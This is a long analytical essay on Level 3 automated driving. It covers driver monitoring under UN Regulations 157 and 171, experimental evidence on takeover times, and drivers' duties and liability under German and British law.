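Governments have kept widening what Level 2 systems may do. In January 2026 the WP.29 working party on automated vehicles discussed a further revision, the 02 series. China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and whether anyone had done evaluations or surveys before amending them again. Norway's representative asked a similar question. According to the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*, the head of the drafting group replied that each phase added new uses and was not meant to repair safety defects. The working party's chair said safety data from any delegation would be welcome.

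That reply did not answer the question, because a new use can be unsafe even if the old ones were not. Norway welcomed the improvements to driver monitoring but feared that more hands-free driving and more manoeuvres started by the car would bring assistance too close to automated driving. The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, also objected, calling the technology "risky" in the headline of *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026).

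WP.29's member countries still adopted the revision in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). It introduces the term "highway-like road". A drafting proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* defines this as a road with at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more, a barrier between the two directions and no level junctions. Pedestrians and cyclists may use such a road, unlike a motorway. Under the proposal, cars on these roads would not have to ask drivers to put their hands on the wheel. Amendments adopted in March 2026 were provisionally due to take effect in October, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29* (2026), so the June revision is unlikely to apply before early 2027.

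### What a camera can detect

A camera can normally detect sleep because the driver's eyes stay closed for long enough to be noticed. Drowsiness comes on gradually, and a drowsy driver still blinks and moves, which is all the availability test in Regulation 157 requires. Mental distraction may leave no visible trace, for instance when a driver looks straight ahead while thinking about an argument at work.

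*UN Regulation No 171* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) defines disengagement as the system's finding that the driver cannot safely perceive, plan or decide, but its tests check the driver's hands and eyes. The introduction states that monitoring looks for physical signs and "is currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement".

The 01 series narrows the gap slightly by requiring the car, in hands-free driving, to ask the driver to look at the road if their gaze has not moved for a significant time. A fixed stare may mean the driver has stopped taking in the traffic, but a daydreaming driver whose eyes wander over the road would not trigger the request.

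Two UN regulations adopted in March 2026 deal with related warnings. Regulation 182 covers systems that detect signs of fatigue, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* (2026). Regulation 183 covers prolonged distraction, which GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026) describes as distraction of the driver's visual focus, a description that again excludes mind-wandering.

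Manufacturers have to satisfy the technical service, but paragraph 6.1 of Regulation 157 sets no maximum error rate for driver monitoring, so two approved cars may differ in how many sleeping drivers they miss. Consumer testing may put more pressure on manufacturers. The draft 2026 driver-monitoring protocol from Euro NCAP (2024), which rates new cars for safety, includes an appendix of "TPR thresholds". These are presumably minimum true positive rates, the share of real cases that a system must catch. Methods for checking such systems are still under study. *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods* (Deans, Guy and colleagues, 2025) reviews them and was commissioned by Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency.

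The error rate matters because false signs of wakefulness can make the system count a sleeping driver as available. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sleeping driver's eyelids and head each produce a false sign once a minute on average, at random. The chance of at least one false sign in any 30 seconds is then 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%, for each criterion. If the errors are independent, both criteria are wrong in about 15% of 30-second periods. When that happens, the system counts the sleeper as available and the 55 seconds start again.

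Requiring two criteria helps only to the extent that they fail independently. The regulation lists blinking and eye closure as separate examples, but one camera may measure both from the eyelids. If glare or a slumped head disrupts both measurements, the chance in this example moves back towards 39%. A manufacturer could make the test stricter, but that would give awake drivers more false warnings, and people who get many of these tend to ignore them or stop using the system.

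*Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025), a review from Virginia Tech, describes studies in which drivers slept, left their seats or drove under the influence. It also says that little is known about how safe Level 3 systems are in real traffic. That makes it hard to say how much driver monitoring contributes to safety.

### Awake, but ready?

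Monitoring can show that a driver is unfit to take over, but it cannot show that the driver has situation awareness, which Hua and colleagues describe as an "updated and meaningful understanding of events in the surrounding environment". Open eyes are some evidence of what Sterz and colleagues call self-control, but very weak evidence of what they call epistemic access.

Suppose two drivers are approaching the same roadworks. One has looked up from the news every half-minute and knows that a lorry is coming up on the left, while the other has been working on a spreadsheet since the last junction without looking up. Both have blinked and moved, so the system counts them as available. When it demands a takeover, both look ahead and grip the wheel, so it counts them as attentive and hands over to each on the same terms.

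The monitoring is still useful. It detects an empty seat and, if it works properly, a sleeping driver, and it starts the handover while the car can still drive itself. Without it, the car might not detect that nobody was available until a driver had to take over.

The test at the handover could still be more demanding without measuring the driver's mental state directly. Hua and colleagues report that people who watch the traffic for longer and spread their gaze more widely tend to have better situation awareness, and a camera can measure both behaviours. A regulation could require the driver to look at the road and the mirrors for some minimum time before a grip on the wheel ends automated driving. However, the car would have to keep driving itself for those extra seconds, possibly in the conditions that triggered the takeover request.

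## Can people take over safely in the time allowed?

Regulation 157 requires the car to keep driving for at least ten seconds after a transition demand starts, unless something severe has failed. In most experiments, people steer or brake well within that time. It is much less clear whether they are driving safely by then, partly because researchers have used the word "takeover" for several different measurements.

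### Four measures of a takeover

When a roadworks warning sounds, a driver who was reading the news puts both hands on the wheel, then steers or brakes. At some point the driver works out which lane is closing and whether a lorry is coming up on the left. The car settles into a steady course later still. These events can be many seconds apart, and their order can vary.

A sensor in the steering wheel or a camera can easily record when the driver's hands reach the wheel, but this is little help in predicting what the driver will do next.

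Measuring a driver's first steering or braking input requires a threshold, because gripping the wheel also moves it slightly. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *Take over!*, counted an input as deliberate once the driver had turned the wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal through 10% of its travel. Several later experiments adopted these values, but others used steering-wheel acceleration or counted any input. Takeover times from different laboratories are therefore only roughly comparable.

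No sensor measures how well a driver understands the surrounding traffic. Eye tracking shows whether the driver looked at the road, the mirrors and the blind spot, but not what the driver took in. Researchers infer understanding from those glances, or they stop the simulation and ask the driver where the other vehicles are.

Researchers measure how stable the driving is by recording how far the car drifts sideways within its lane, how many small, quick steering corrections the driver makes, and how hard the driver brakes or swerves. A simulator logs all this automatically, but on a test track or public road, researchers have to fit the car with cameras and other instruments, and sometimes work out the timings from the video by hand.

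### Steering before looking

Gold and colleagues ran their experiment in a BMW simulator that moves with the simulated car. Thirty-two BMW employees, aged 28 on average, let the car drive at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway while they did a visual task on a screen. The researchers told them the system was flawless and needed no watching unless it asked them to take over.

After about 14 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved aside and revealed a crash in the lane ahead, just as a tone sounded and an icon lit up. Half the drivers had 5 seconds before they would reach the crash, and the other half had 7. The middle lane was free. A comparison group drove the same road manually and got no warning.

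| Average result | 5 s before the crash | 7 s before the crash |
|---|---|---|
| First braking input after automated driving | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First steering input after automated driving | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Acceleration in the manoeuvre, after automated driving | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Acceleration in the manoeuvre, manual drivers | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers with the 5-second warning took over faster than those with 7 seconds, but they drove worse. Three of them were so overwhelmed that they came to a complete stop unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Drivers with 7 seconds braked less often and more often steered around the crash. Only a minority in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so a car in the blind spot could have caused a second crash.

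The acceleration figures combine braking and swerving, and show how close the tyres came to losing grip. Drivers with a 7-second warning had more time left after their first input than the manual drivers who saw the crash 5 seconds ahead, yet their acceleration was about twice as high, so a shortage of time can't explain the difference. The manual drivers had been watching the road, while the others had to take in the situation after the warning. The groups were small, though, and this last comparison is between 13 drivers and 5.

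*Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and Lai, 2014) reports another simulator experiment, which shows how long the after-effects can last. The automation switched off either at regular intervals or whenever drivers had looked away from the road for long enough. When the intervals were regular, so that drivers could predict the switch, they looked at the road more steadily and, after a lag of about 10 seconds, also steered more steadily. In both conditions, drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane, during which a car travelling at 95 km/h covers about a kilometre.

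A car can wander a little more than usual for 40 seconds without leaving its lane, so this result doesn't mean that drivers are dangerous for that long. The automation in this experiment also switched off without the advance notice that Regulation 157 requires. Still, the result shows that a takeover time of two or three seconds leaves out much of the time drivers need to steer steadily again.

Seven seconds is still a common warning time in experiments. In *Adaptive Time Budgets*, a simulator study from Delft, drivers travelling at 100 km/h were warned 7 seconds before a collision while busy with a memory task. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) adds a measure of comfort, for which drivers marked on a scale how many seconds more or fewer they would have liked. This measure is useful for designing a car people will want to use, but drivers who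 never checked their blind spot may also feel they had plenty of time.

### What slows drivers down

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) provides the broadest evidence on takeover time. It covers 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The 520 average takeover times from these studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Where studies had compared two conditions directly, Zhang and colleagues calculated the average difference in takeover time.

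| Comparison | Change in average takeover time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Long warning time rather than short | +1.35 s | More than five studies |
| Holding a device rather than hands free | +1.33 s | More than five studies |
| Eyes closed rather than alert with no task | +1.19 s | Five studies or fewer |
| Other traffic rather than an empty road | +0.49 s | Five studies or fewer |
| Visual task, hands free, rather than no task | +0.29 s | More than five studies |
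| Warning predictable rather than unexpected | −0.54 s | Five studies or fewer |
| Second takeover rather than first | −1.00 s | More than five studies |
| Sound or vibration rather than a visual signal alone | −1.41 s | Five studies or fewer |

Holding a device delays a takeover more than four times as much as looking at a fixed screen, probably because moving the arms from a phone to the wheel takes longer than noticing and processing the warning. This is a problem for Regulation 157, which requires the car's own screen to go dark but has no such requirement for phones. Zhang and colleagues recommend banning hand-held tasks if a takeover can be urgent.

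Drivers take over more slowly when they have a longer warning because they use the extra time to check the mirrors and adjust the seat before they take control. In one study with a 60-second countdown, they took over after 19.8 seconds on average. Takeover time can therefore be long because a driver is being careful, or short because a driver is panicking.

Traffic has a moderate effect, presumably because drivers have to look around and decide what other people are about to do. Gold and colleagues kept the middle lane clear, so their drivers faced an easier decision than many drivers would on real roads.

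Practice shortens takeover times considerably, so the published averages are probably too low. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through more than one condition, so many of the recorded takeovers were not their first. Owners of a Level 3 car would also get practice every time they left the motorway, but those takeovers are predictable. They might meet missing lane markings only a few times a year.

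Age had no consistent effect, even in studies that compared people of about 20 with people of about 70. This does not mean that age can be ignored. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers react more slowly but are more cautious, and so take over promptly even when they could wait.

The experiments provide little evidence about people over 80, or about the full range of licence holders. In Germany, people do not lose their licence solely because of normal mental decline in old age, according to *Psychologische Anforderungen an die Nutzung automatisierter Fahrfunktionen* (2022), a position paper by the German Road Safety Council (DVR). The council argues that anyone fit to drive must be able to use these systems safely, and that existing studies do not reflect this requirement.

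Drowsiness is harder to study, and Zhang and colleagues could not include it in their statistical model because too few experiments had recorded it. The eyes-closed result comes from a handful of studies, and volunteers who shut their eyes on request are not in the same state as drivers who have dozed off. The German council describes the underlying problem as an inverted U, in which people perform best when moderately stimulated and worse when bored or overloaded. A takeover can move a driver from boredom to overload within seconds.

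*Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026), a study of warnings that combine smell and sound, cites earlier studies in which long, uneventful automated drives made people sleepier and less ready to respond. To reproduce this state, its protocol had participants do nothing but watch the road during 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving. This suggests a trade-off, because reading occupies the driver's eyes and perhaps hands, but a driver with nothing to read may struggle to stay awake.

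### Why an average is the wrong basis for a rule

A ten-second wait is more than three times the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, but a time limit that suits the average driver can be too short for many others. If a car allowed exactly the median time, half of all takeovers would come too late.

Takeover times also have a long tail on the slow side. Nobody can respond in less than about half a second, but there is no similar upper limit. Zhang and colleagues found that the spread of takeover times grows with the average (correlation 0.82), so whatever slows the typical driver tends to lengthen the tail as well. The averages also leave out some of the slowest people, because a participant who never reacted before the simulated crash has no takeover time.

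In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured how much takeover times vary. Twenty-six people drove in a simulator at 70 mph (113 km/h), once while watching the system and once while reading. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a voice asked them to resume control or told them automation was available. They faced no obstacle or deadline, and the researchers told them to comply only when they felt it was safe.

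The median takeover took 4.6 seconds when people had nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds when they were reading. Surprisingly, the slowest takeover was in the group with nothing else to do, at 25.7 seconds, compared with 21.0 seconds for the slowest in the reading group.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many takeovers would miss a ten-second limit. Suppose that the logarithm of the takeover time follows a bell curve, which is a common assumption for reaction times. The median m and the interquartile range R (the width of the middle half of the results) then fix the spread σ of the curve:

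σ = arsinh(R ÷ 2m) ÷ 0.674

For the reading condition, m is 6.06 seconds and R is 2.39 seconds, so σ is about 0.29. Ten seconds is ln(10 ÷ 6.06) ÷ 0.29, or about 1.7, standard deviations above the median. About 4% of takeovers, or one in 24, therefore take longer than ten seconds. Without reading, the same calculation gives about 0.15%.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. A real alarm would make people respond faster, and these drivers had to press a button on a touch screen, which is slower than grabbing the wheel. But they were awake, they expected a request at any moment, and none was older than 52.

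The bell curve also underestimates how often takeovers are very slow. In *Transition to Manual*, Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017) gave the same spoken requests to 12 drivers using a Tesla's Level 2 Autopilot on two English motorways. The median takeover time was 3.08 seconds, and the formula predicts that about one takeover in 90,000 would last longer than ten seconds. The experiment's design allowed for about 144 takeovers, and one of them took 15.4 seconds.

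Typical takeover times therefore tell us very little about the slowest ones. Eriksson and colleagues propose designing for everyone from the 5th to the 95th percentile, as furniture designers do. This is better than designing for the average, but it leaves out the slowest 5% of drivers, which is much harder to accept on a motorway than in furniture design. Zhang and colleagues suggest that accidents may come from takeover times beyond the 99.999th percentile, for example when a driver is asleep.

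To be 95% confident that fewer than one takeover in 1,000 is late, researchers would have to observe about 3,000 in a row without a late one, which is more than any ordinary experiment can include. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work that most published results are still averages. Zhang and colleagues therefore call their own results unsuitable for "proposing generic guidelines about what time budget constitutes safety".

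### What happens to a driver who is late

Defenders of Regulation 157 can reasonably reply that the car stops by itself if the driver is late. If 4% of drivers who are reading respond late, the car begins to slow down in those cases, and a driver who takes 20 seconds will normally find it stopped or nearly stopped.

The obstacle experiments are also weaker evidence against the regulation than they seem. Gold and colleagues had drivers respond to a crash ahead, a task that Regulation 157 assigns to the car. At 120 km/h, a 5-second warning leaves 167 m. A car braking at 5 m/s² needs 111 m to stop, so an approved system should have been able to stop behind the crash without the driver's help. The drivers' poor performance is a reason to leave this task to the car.

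Approved cars also warn more forcefully than most simulators. Hua and colleagues describe how Mercedes' Drive Pilot signals a takeover request with red lights in the steering wheel, a chime and a tightening seat belt. If the driver doesn't respond within ten seconds, the car stops and contacts the emergency services.

However, stopping can also be dangerous. The versions of the Mercedes and BMW systems that worked at up to 60 km/h stopped in their lane and could not pull over to the shoulder. In a traffic jam this is a nuisance, but if the jam has just cleared, it leaves a stationary car in front of people who are speeding up. A rule that relies on the automatic stop is therefore safer the less often drivers need it. Drivers who are slow to take over still matter, but more because their cars may stop in traffic than because they may miss a hazard.

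### The driver who responds in time

The automatic stop protects a driver who doesn't take over in time, but not one who takes the wheel after three seconds without understanding the situation.

The experiments suggest that the more common problem is drivers taking control before they understand the situation or, in the terms of Sterz and colleagues, having causal power well before epistemic access. Drivers with a 7-second warning made their first input after three or four seconds, usually without looking over their shoulder first. In an approved car, the driver alone would then have been in control when any instability of the kind Merat and colleagues measured began.

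The drivers in Gold's experiment rushed because a crash was seconds away, but people take longer when they have more time. The drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, who knew that nothing was urgent, waited until they were ready and reported only a moderate workload. If drivers understood that the car would keep driving for ten seconds, they might use that time to look around.

The alarm in an approved car grows more insistent within four seconds, but the median driver who was reading in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment needed about six to take over. A typical driver who was reading and responded sensibly would therefore still be putting the magazine away when the alarm intensified. Some drivers would stay calm and others would grab the wheel, but I know of no experiment that establishes how many would do each.

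Hua and colleagues found no universally accepted threshold for a safe takeover time. They judge that ten seconds is often enough after an undemanding activity, but that drivers may need longer if an obstacle appears suddenly or they were absorbed in a task. More time would help only drivers who use it, though. Zhang and colleagues prefer giving drivers more notice, through longer-range sensors or radio messages from other vehicles, and training them to take over. They expect little benefit from new kinds of warning.

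More notice is often possible. A car with an up-to-date map can identify a motorway exit or long-standing roadworks minutes in advance, and prompt the driver to get ready without any alarm. Eriksson and Stanton point out that such routine handovers are more frequent than emergencies, yet researchers have studied them far less.

### What simulators cannot show

Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis took place in a real car. Participants in a simulator know they can't get hurt, which may make them slower to respond than they would be on a road. They also know that researchers are watching them, which may make them more alert than they would be driving home from work.

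Eriksson and colleagues found that drivers took over about 1.5 seconds faster on the motorway than in the simulator. Fear of a real crash may explain some of this difference. But the motorway drivers, who were in Teslas, also had extra training and could switch the system off with a stalk or the brake instead of a touch screen.

The researchers still consider simulators valid for comparing conditions, because the two sets of times had a correlation of 0.97. But they had sorted both sets from fastest to slowest before comparing them, and almost any two sorted lists of reaction times will correlate strongly. The result shows that the two distributions have a similar shape, but not that someone who is slow in a simulator is also slow on the road.

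Simulator results are probably most reliable for showing whether something speeds up or slows a takeover. If holding a tablet delays people's takeovers in a laboratory, holding a phone very likely delays them on a motorway. The exact number of seconds a takeover needs is much less certain, and a legal time limit depends on that number.

Recordings of everyday driving avoid the artificial setting, but they make response times harder to measure. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* uses data from Level 2 cars, whose drivers often take over on their own initiative. Without a warning to measure from, the researchers time the driver's first action relative to the moment when the system disengaged. This can show how people brake and accelerate around a takeover, but not how long a driver who has been reading needs after a transition demand.

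Approved Level 3 cars could provide the missing evidence, because they issue real takeover demands to drivers who have actually been reading. So far there is very little such evidence. Hua and colleagues found no crashes involving Mercedes' or BMW's Level 3 systems in American federal crash data up to June 2025. But Mercedes was then the only company offering such a system in the United States, in two states and mostly for traffic jams. With so few cars in use, the absence of crashes is almost no evidence about events that happen in one takeover in 100,000.

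## What must the driver do under German and British law?

Regulation 157 fixes how long the car must keep driving after a transition demand, but national law decides how quickly the driver must respond. National law also decides whether a driver who is reading has to act when something is plainly wrong and the car gives no warning. A German driver may have to step in without a demand, whereas Britain's new scheme requires a response only to a demand.

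### What the German Act requires of the car

Germany added sections 1a and 1b to its Road Traffic Act (Straßenverkehrsgesetz, StVG) in June 2017, three years before WP.29 adopted Regulation 157. Section 1a(1) permits automated driving as long as the driver uses the system as intended. Under section 1a(2), reproduced in Haufe's *§§ 1*, a legal publisher's text of the Act, the car's equipment must be able to:

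- carry out the driving task, including steering, braking and accelerating, once the driver has switched it on
- obey the traffic rules that apply to drivers
- let the driver override it by hand or switch it off at any time
- recognise when the driver needs to take over
- signal this to the driver "with sufficient time reserve" (mit ausreichender Zeitreserve), by light, sound, touch or some other perceptible means
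- alert the driver to any use that contradicts the manufacturer's system description.

The manufacturer must make a binding declaration in that description that the car meets all six requirements. Section 1a(3) also requires the system to comply with international rules that apply in Germany, such as Regulation 157, or to hold a special EU approval. Under section 1a(4), whoever switches the system on and uses it remains the driver, even while the car steers itself.

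The Act doesn't define "as intended", so what counts depends largely on the manufacturer's description. In March 2017 the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's federal states, objected that it was at least very questionable to let manufacturers define proper use when drivers' liability depended on the definition. The federal government replied that it did not expect manufacturers to describe their systems more restrictively than the law allowed, because that would reduce their sales. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines ... Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes* (2017) contains both the objections and the reply.

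That is probably true of the advertising, but a manufacturer also has a reason to write a cautious manual. The more situations the manual excludes, such as heavy spray or low sun, the more often a driver can be at fault for not noticing that one has arisen.

### What the driver may and must do

Section 1b(1) allows drivers to turn away from the traffic and from controlling the car, but they must remain "ready to perceive" (wahrnehmungsbereit) so that they can meet the duties in section 1b(2) at any time.

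Section 1b(2) requires the driver to take over without delay when the system issues a takeover request. The same duty applies when the driver recognises, or must recognise from "obvious circumstances" (offensichtliche Umstände), that the conditions for using the system as intended no longer hold.

The government's draft listed only the driver's duties to take over. The Bundesrat complained that the draft did not make clear how attentive a driver had to be, and asked for a clear statement of what drivers could do at the wheel. The government said it would consider proposing a new first paragraph on what the law expects of drivers. The paragraph that Parliament enacted allows drivers to look away but does not name any specific activities they may do.

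Without the permission, a driver who looks away from the road is likely to be negligent. This is still true in a Level 2 car, according to the German government's official evaluation of the Act, *Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren* (2021).

### How much time is sufficient?

The phrase "sufficient time reserve" came out of the same dispute. The draft had required the car to signal "in good time" (rechtzeitig), which the Bundesrat considered too weak. It wanted the law to give drivers at least the human reaction time, which it put at 1.5 to 2 seconds, plus a safety margin. The Bundesregierung agreed to change the wording but left the minimum to future international rules.

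Parliament thus replaced one vague expression with another, though the Bundesrat's figure might have been worse. It would have set a minimum based on reaction time, which reflects how fast people can move their hands, and a manufacturer could have cited that minimum as the legal standard. Drivers in Gold and colleagues' experiment had 5 seconds and still steered and braked badly.

International rules have only partly filled the gap, since Regulation 157 sets no figure for unplanned events either. It does come close to meeting another of the Bundesrat's requests, that a system should warn the driver first and hand over only once the driver has taken control.

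The time reserve is a requirement for the car, while the driver must take over "without delay" (unverzüglich). The Bundesrat also wanted Parliament to define this term more precisely, but the government refused because it is an established legal term meaning "without culpable hesitation". According to the government's evaluation, whether a driver has met this standard depends on the individual case.

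One advantage of a fault-based standard over a fixed time limit is that it takes account of what the driver does before responding. Suppose two drivers each take six seconds to respond, about the median for people who were reading in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment. One checks the mirrors and works out which lane is closing, while the other finishes an article on a phone. A time limit would treat both alike, but only the second driver is clearly at fault for the delay. However, under a fault-based standard, a careful driver can't know beforehand how much looking around a court will accept.

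### What must a driver be ready to perceive?

The Act defines readiness only by its purpose. Drivers must be able to notice whatever would trigger their duty to take over. They therefore may not sleep, or presumably do anything so absorbing that they would miss the alarm. They must also be able to notice obvious circumstances for which there is no alarm, so the German duty is broader than the availability requirement in Regulation 157.

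A driver working on a spreadsheet with noise-cancelling headphones on would pass the car's monitoring, but a German court might find them insufficiently ready. The system classes the driver as available because they blink and move, and they would feel a vibrating seat. However, they might not hear the horn if the car drifted out of its lane and another motorist tried to warn them.

The Bundesrat asked whether drivers could use a mobile phone, since the ordinary traffic rules prohibit holding one while driving. Section 1b doesn't mention phones, and under section 1a(4) the person using the system is still a driver. A driver who wants to avoid this legal uncertainty would be wise to use the car's own screen.

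### When is a circumstance obvious?

What counts as obvious depends on how much the driver should be watching, as the Bundesrat showed with three examples. If drivers had to supervise the car all the time, it would be obvious that the car had missed a speed sign and was going too fast. If they had to watch only part of the time, sudden snowfall would be obvious, but not a missed sign. If they could turn away completely, hardly anything less than every warning light flashing at once would be obvious.

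Section 1b(1) rules out a duty of constant supervision, since it lets drivers turn their attention away from driving, but it leaves open which of the other two applies. The Bundesrat had asked for examples in the statute, but the enacted text contains none.

Suppose the reader on the motorway is travelling at 95 km/h when a sensor develops a fault that the software doesn't detect. The car drifts over the edge line onto the rumble strip, jerks back into its lane, and does the same again a few seconds later. The system issues no transition demand and leaves the news on the screen.

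The driver was entitled to be reading and has not ignored a demand to take over. Whether the driver had a duty to take over anyway depends on whether they had to recognise that the conditions for intended use no longer held. The manufacturer's description determines those conditions, but it is hard to imagine a description that covers a system unable to stay in its lane. A driver who looks up and understands what is happening must take over at once. Even if the driver keeps reading, a court would probably find the circumstances obvious, because a driver can hear and feel a rumble strip without looking at the road.

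The result changes if the fault is visible only through the windscreen. Suppose the car misses a temporary 60 km/h sign and continues at 95. A driver looking at the news can't see the sign, and treating the mistake as obvious would undo the permission to look away. But actual knowledge is enough to create a duty, so a driver who happens to look up and see the sign can, oddly, come under a duty that one who never looks up avoids.

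Even in the rumble strip case, it is hard to say when the duty began. The first jolt could have been a pothole. If the driver realises at the second jolt that something is wrong and then needs six seconds to take over, the car covers another 160 m. The faulty system is still steering during those six seconds, whereas after an ordinary transition demand a working system would be. The driver also has no guaranteed ten seconds and must first work out what has gone wrong.

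The Bundesrat also noted that a danger can arise while every condition for intended use still holds, for instance on a dry motorway within the system's speed range. It suggested an express duty to take over whenever necessary to avert an immediate danger, but Section 1b contains none. A court could perhaps reach the same result by reasoning that a system that fails to brake for a stationary van is no longer working as described.

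### Can the driver override the car "at any time"?

The Act requires that the driver be able to either override the system or switch it off. The Bundesrat suggested requiring both. The Bundesregierung replied that this would contradict Article 8 of the Vienna Convention, which accepts either, but did not explain why a country could not require more than the treaty's minimum. In practice, Regulation 157 provides for both.

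The German Act's words "at any time" are harder to reconcile with Regulation 157, which lets a car suppress a driver's input that is creating an imminent collision risk and delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre. For a second or two, a driver might be unable to override the system or switch it off. Approval under the regulation doesn't by itself resolve this, because section 1a(3) requires the car to meet both the national list and the international rules.

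One way to avoid the conflict is to read "at any time" as covering the whole journey but not every instant of an emergency. The drafting history gives this reading some support. According to the German government's evaluation, Japan and Germany led the drafting of the technical requirements, with section 1a already in mind. It would be strange if Germany had helped write a regulation that its own law did not accept. Still, if the car cancels a driver's correct swerve, the literal wording favours the driver. Manufacturers can avoid the dispute by not using either exception, since both are optional.

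### Who bears the cost of a late takeover?

The Bundesrat complained generally that the bill shifted the remaining risks "to a high degree" onto drivers. It cited a 2016 survey by the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv), in which two thirds of consumers were mostly doubtful about driverless cars and 63% worried about liability and data protection. The survey is only indirect evidence, because the bill covered cars that still had a driver. But the concern over liability was relevant, because the law makes drivers responsible for the car's driving even when it allows them not to watch.

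If a late takeover ends in a crash, injured people do not have to prove whether the human or the software was too slow. Section 7 StVG makes the keeper of the car, usually its owner, liable regardless of fault. The only general exception is force majeure, and the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages explain that a failure of the automation does not normally qualify. Compulsory insurance covers the claim, and the injured person can sue the insurer directly.

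Drivers are liable under section 18 only if they were at fault, but the law presumes fault unless they prove that they took proper care. Drivers who responded late must show that the delay was not their fault, and those who received no demand to take over may have to show that nothing was obviously wrong.

The Bundesrat wanted to make manufacturers strictly liable too, in proportion to how much of the driving their systems did. It argued that consumers would struggle to prove a technical defect. The government rejected the idea because it considered existing product liability law sufficient, but it insisted that section 1a(4) did not mean that the driver was always liable and the manufacturer never. This arrangement protects the injured person well, while the driver's position depends much more on evidence.

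Section 63a provides some of that evidence. The car must store the time and its satellite position when control passes between driver and system, when the system demands a takeover, and when a technical fault occurs. The purpose was partly to stop drivers from simply blaming the system, but the same record can clear a driver who never received a demand. (Regulation 157 has its own requirements for a data recorder.)

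The Bundesrat had asked for the exact time to be recorded because it shows how long the driver took, which helps determine whether the driver took over without delay. It also wanted the car to record the reason for each demand, pointing out that an unread speed sign is less urgent than an impending crash. The Bundesregierung initially resisted storing more than the basic facts, on data protection grounds. The final Act added time and position, but not the reason.

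The record would therefore show the same six seconds whether the driver checked the mirrors or finished the article. In the rumble strip example, it would show that there was no transition demand, but not whether the driver felt the jolts. It would also omit any fault that the software never detected.

### An evaluation without any cars

Section 1c required the transport ministry to evaluate the new rules scientifically after the end of 2019. The federal government delivered the evaluation in April 2021 as Bundestag paper 19/28800. By then, Germany had registered no cars under section 1a, and the government knew of no application to approve one. Regulation 157 had been in force for only three months.

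The evaluation therefore drew on technical rules, developments abroad and research projects, and could not test how drivers coped with their duties. It listed fatigue and which activities are suitable during automated driving as topics for research, although Parliament had already let drivers turn their attention away from the road four years earlier. The evaluation also treats a failure to take over as the driver's responsibility, even though the car must be able to stop automatically if that happens.

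Mercedes and BMW later obtained approval for Level 3 systems but withdrew the systems from the market in 2026, so courts have few cases in which to clarify the Act.

In January 2026 the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), Bundestag paper 21/3505, proposed replacing "highly or fully automated" with "automated" in both sections, without changing the driver's duties. The old terms had become confusing because "highly automated" in German usage meant Level 3, whereas SAE's "high driving automation" is Level 4.

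The Bundestag passed the bill on 26 March 2026, with amendments that do not touch sections 1a and 1b (Bundestag, *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften*, 2026). The states' chamber consented on 8 May (Bundesrat, *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften*, 2026). An unrelated part of the act, which lengthens the limitation period for traffic fines, has applied since 1 July (Pappelbaum, *Neue Verjährungsfrist für Bußgeldbescheide ab 1. Juli 2026*, 2026). These changes do not make "sufficient", "ready to perceive" or "obvious" any more precise.

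### Britain's user-in-charge

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a new legal status, the user-in-charge. Section 46 defines this as a person who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it, while an authorised automated feature is engaged. Under section 1, a vehicle using such a feature must be able to drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention.

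While the feature is driving, section 47 gives the user-in-charge immunity from offences caused by the way the vehicle drives. If the car misses a temporary 60 km/h sign while the user-in-charge is reading the news, the user-in-charge has not committed a speeding offence. Regulators deal instead with the authorised self-driving entity, the company responsible for the system's behaviour. The user-in-charge must still hold a licence and be fit to drive, and remains responsible for things like insurance.

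The most important limit on the immunity concerns the transition demand, which Section 7 describes as a demand to take control by the end of a set transition period. The period must be long enough for the person to prepare and take over, and the vehicle must keep driving safely and legally until it ends. The vehicle must also be able to deal safely with a person who doesn't respond. Like the German Act, the British Act doesn't specify the period in seconds, and it leaves the details to the authorisation requirements.

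The user-in-charge keeps the immunity until the transition period ends or they take control, whichever comes first. Someone who sleeps through the demand therefore has a driver's responsibilities once the period ends, when the car may be stopping in a motorway lane.

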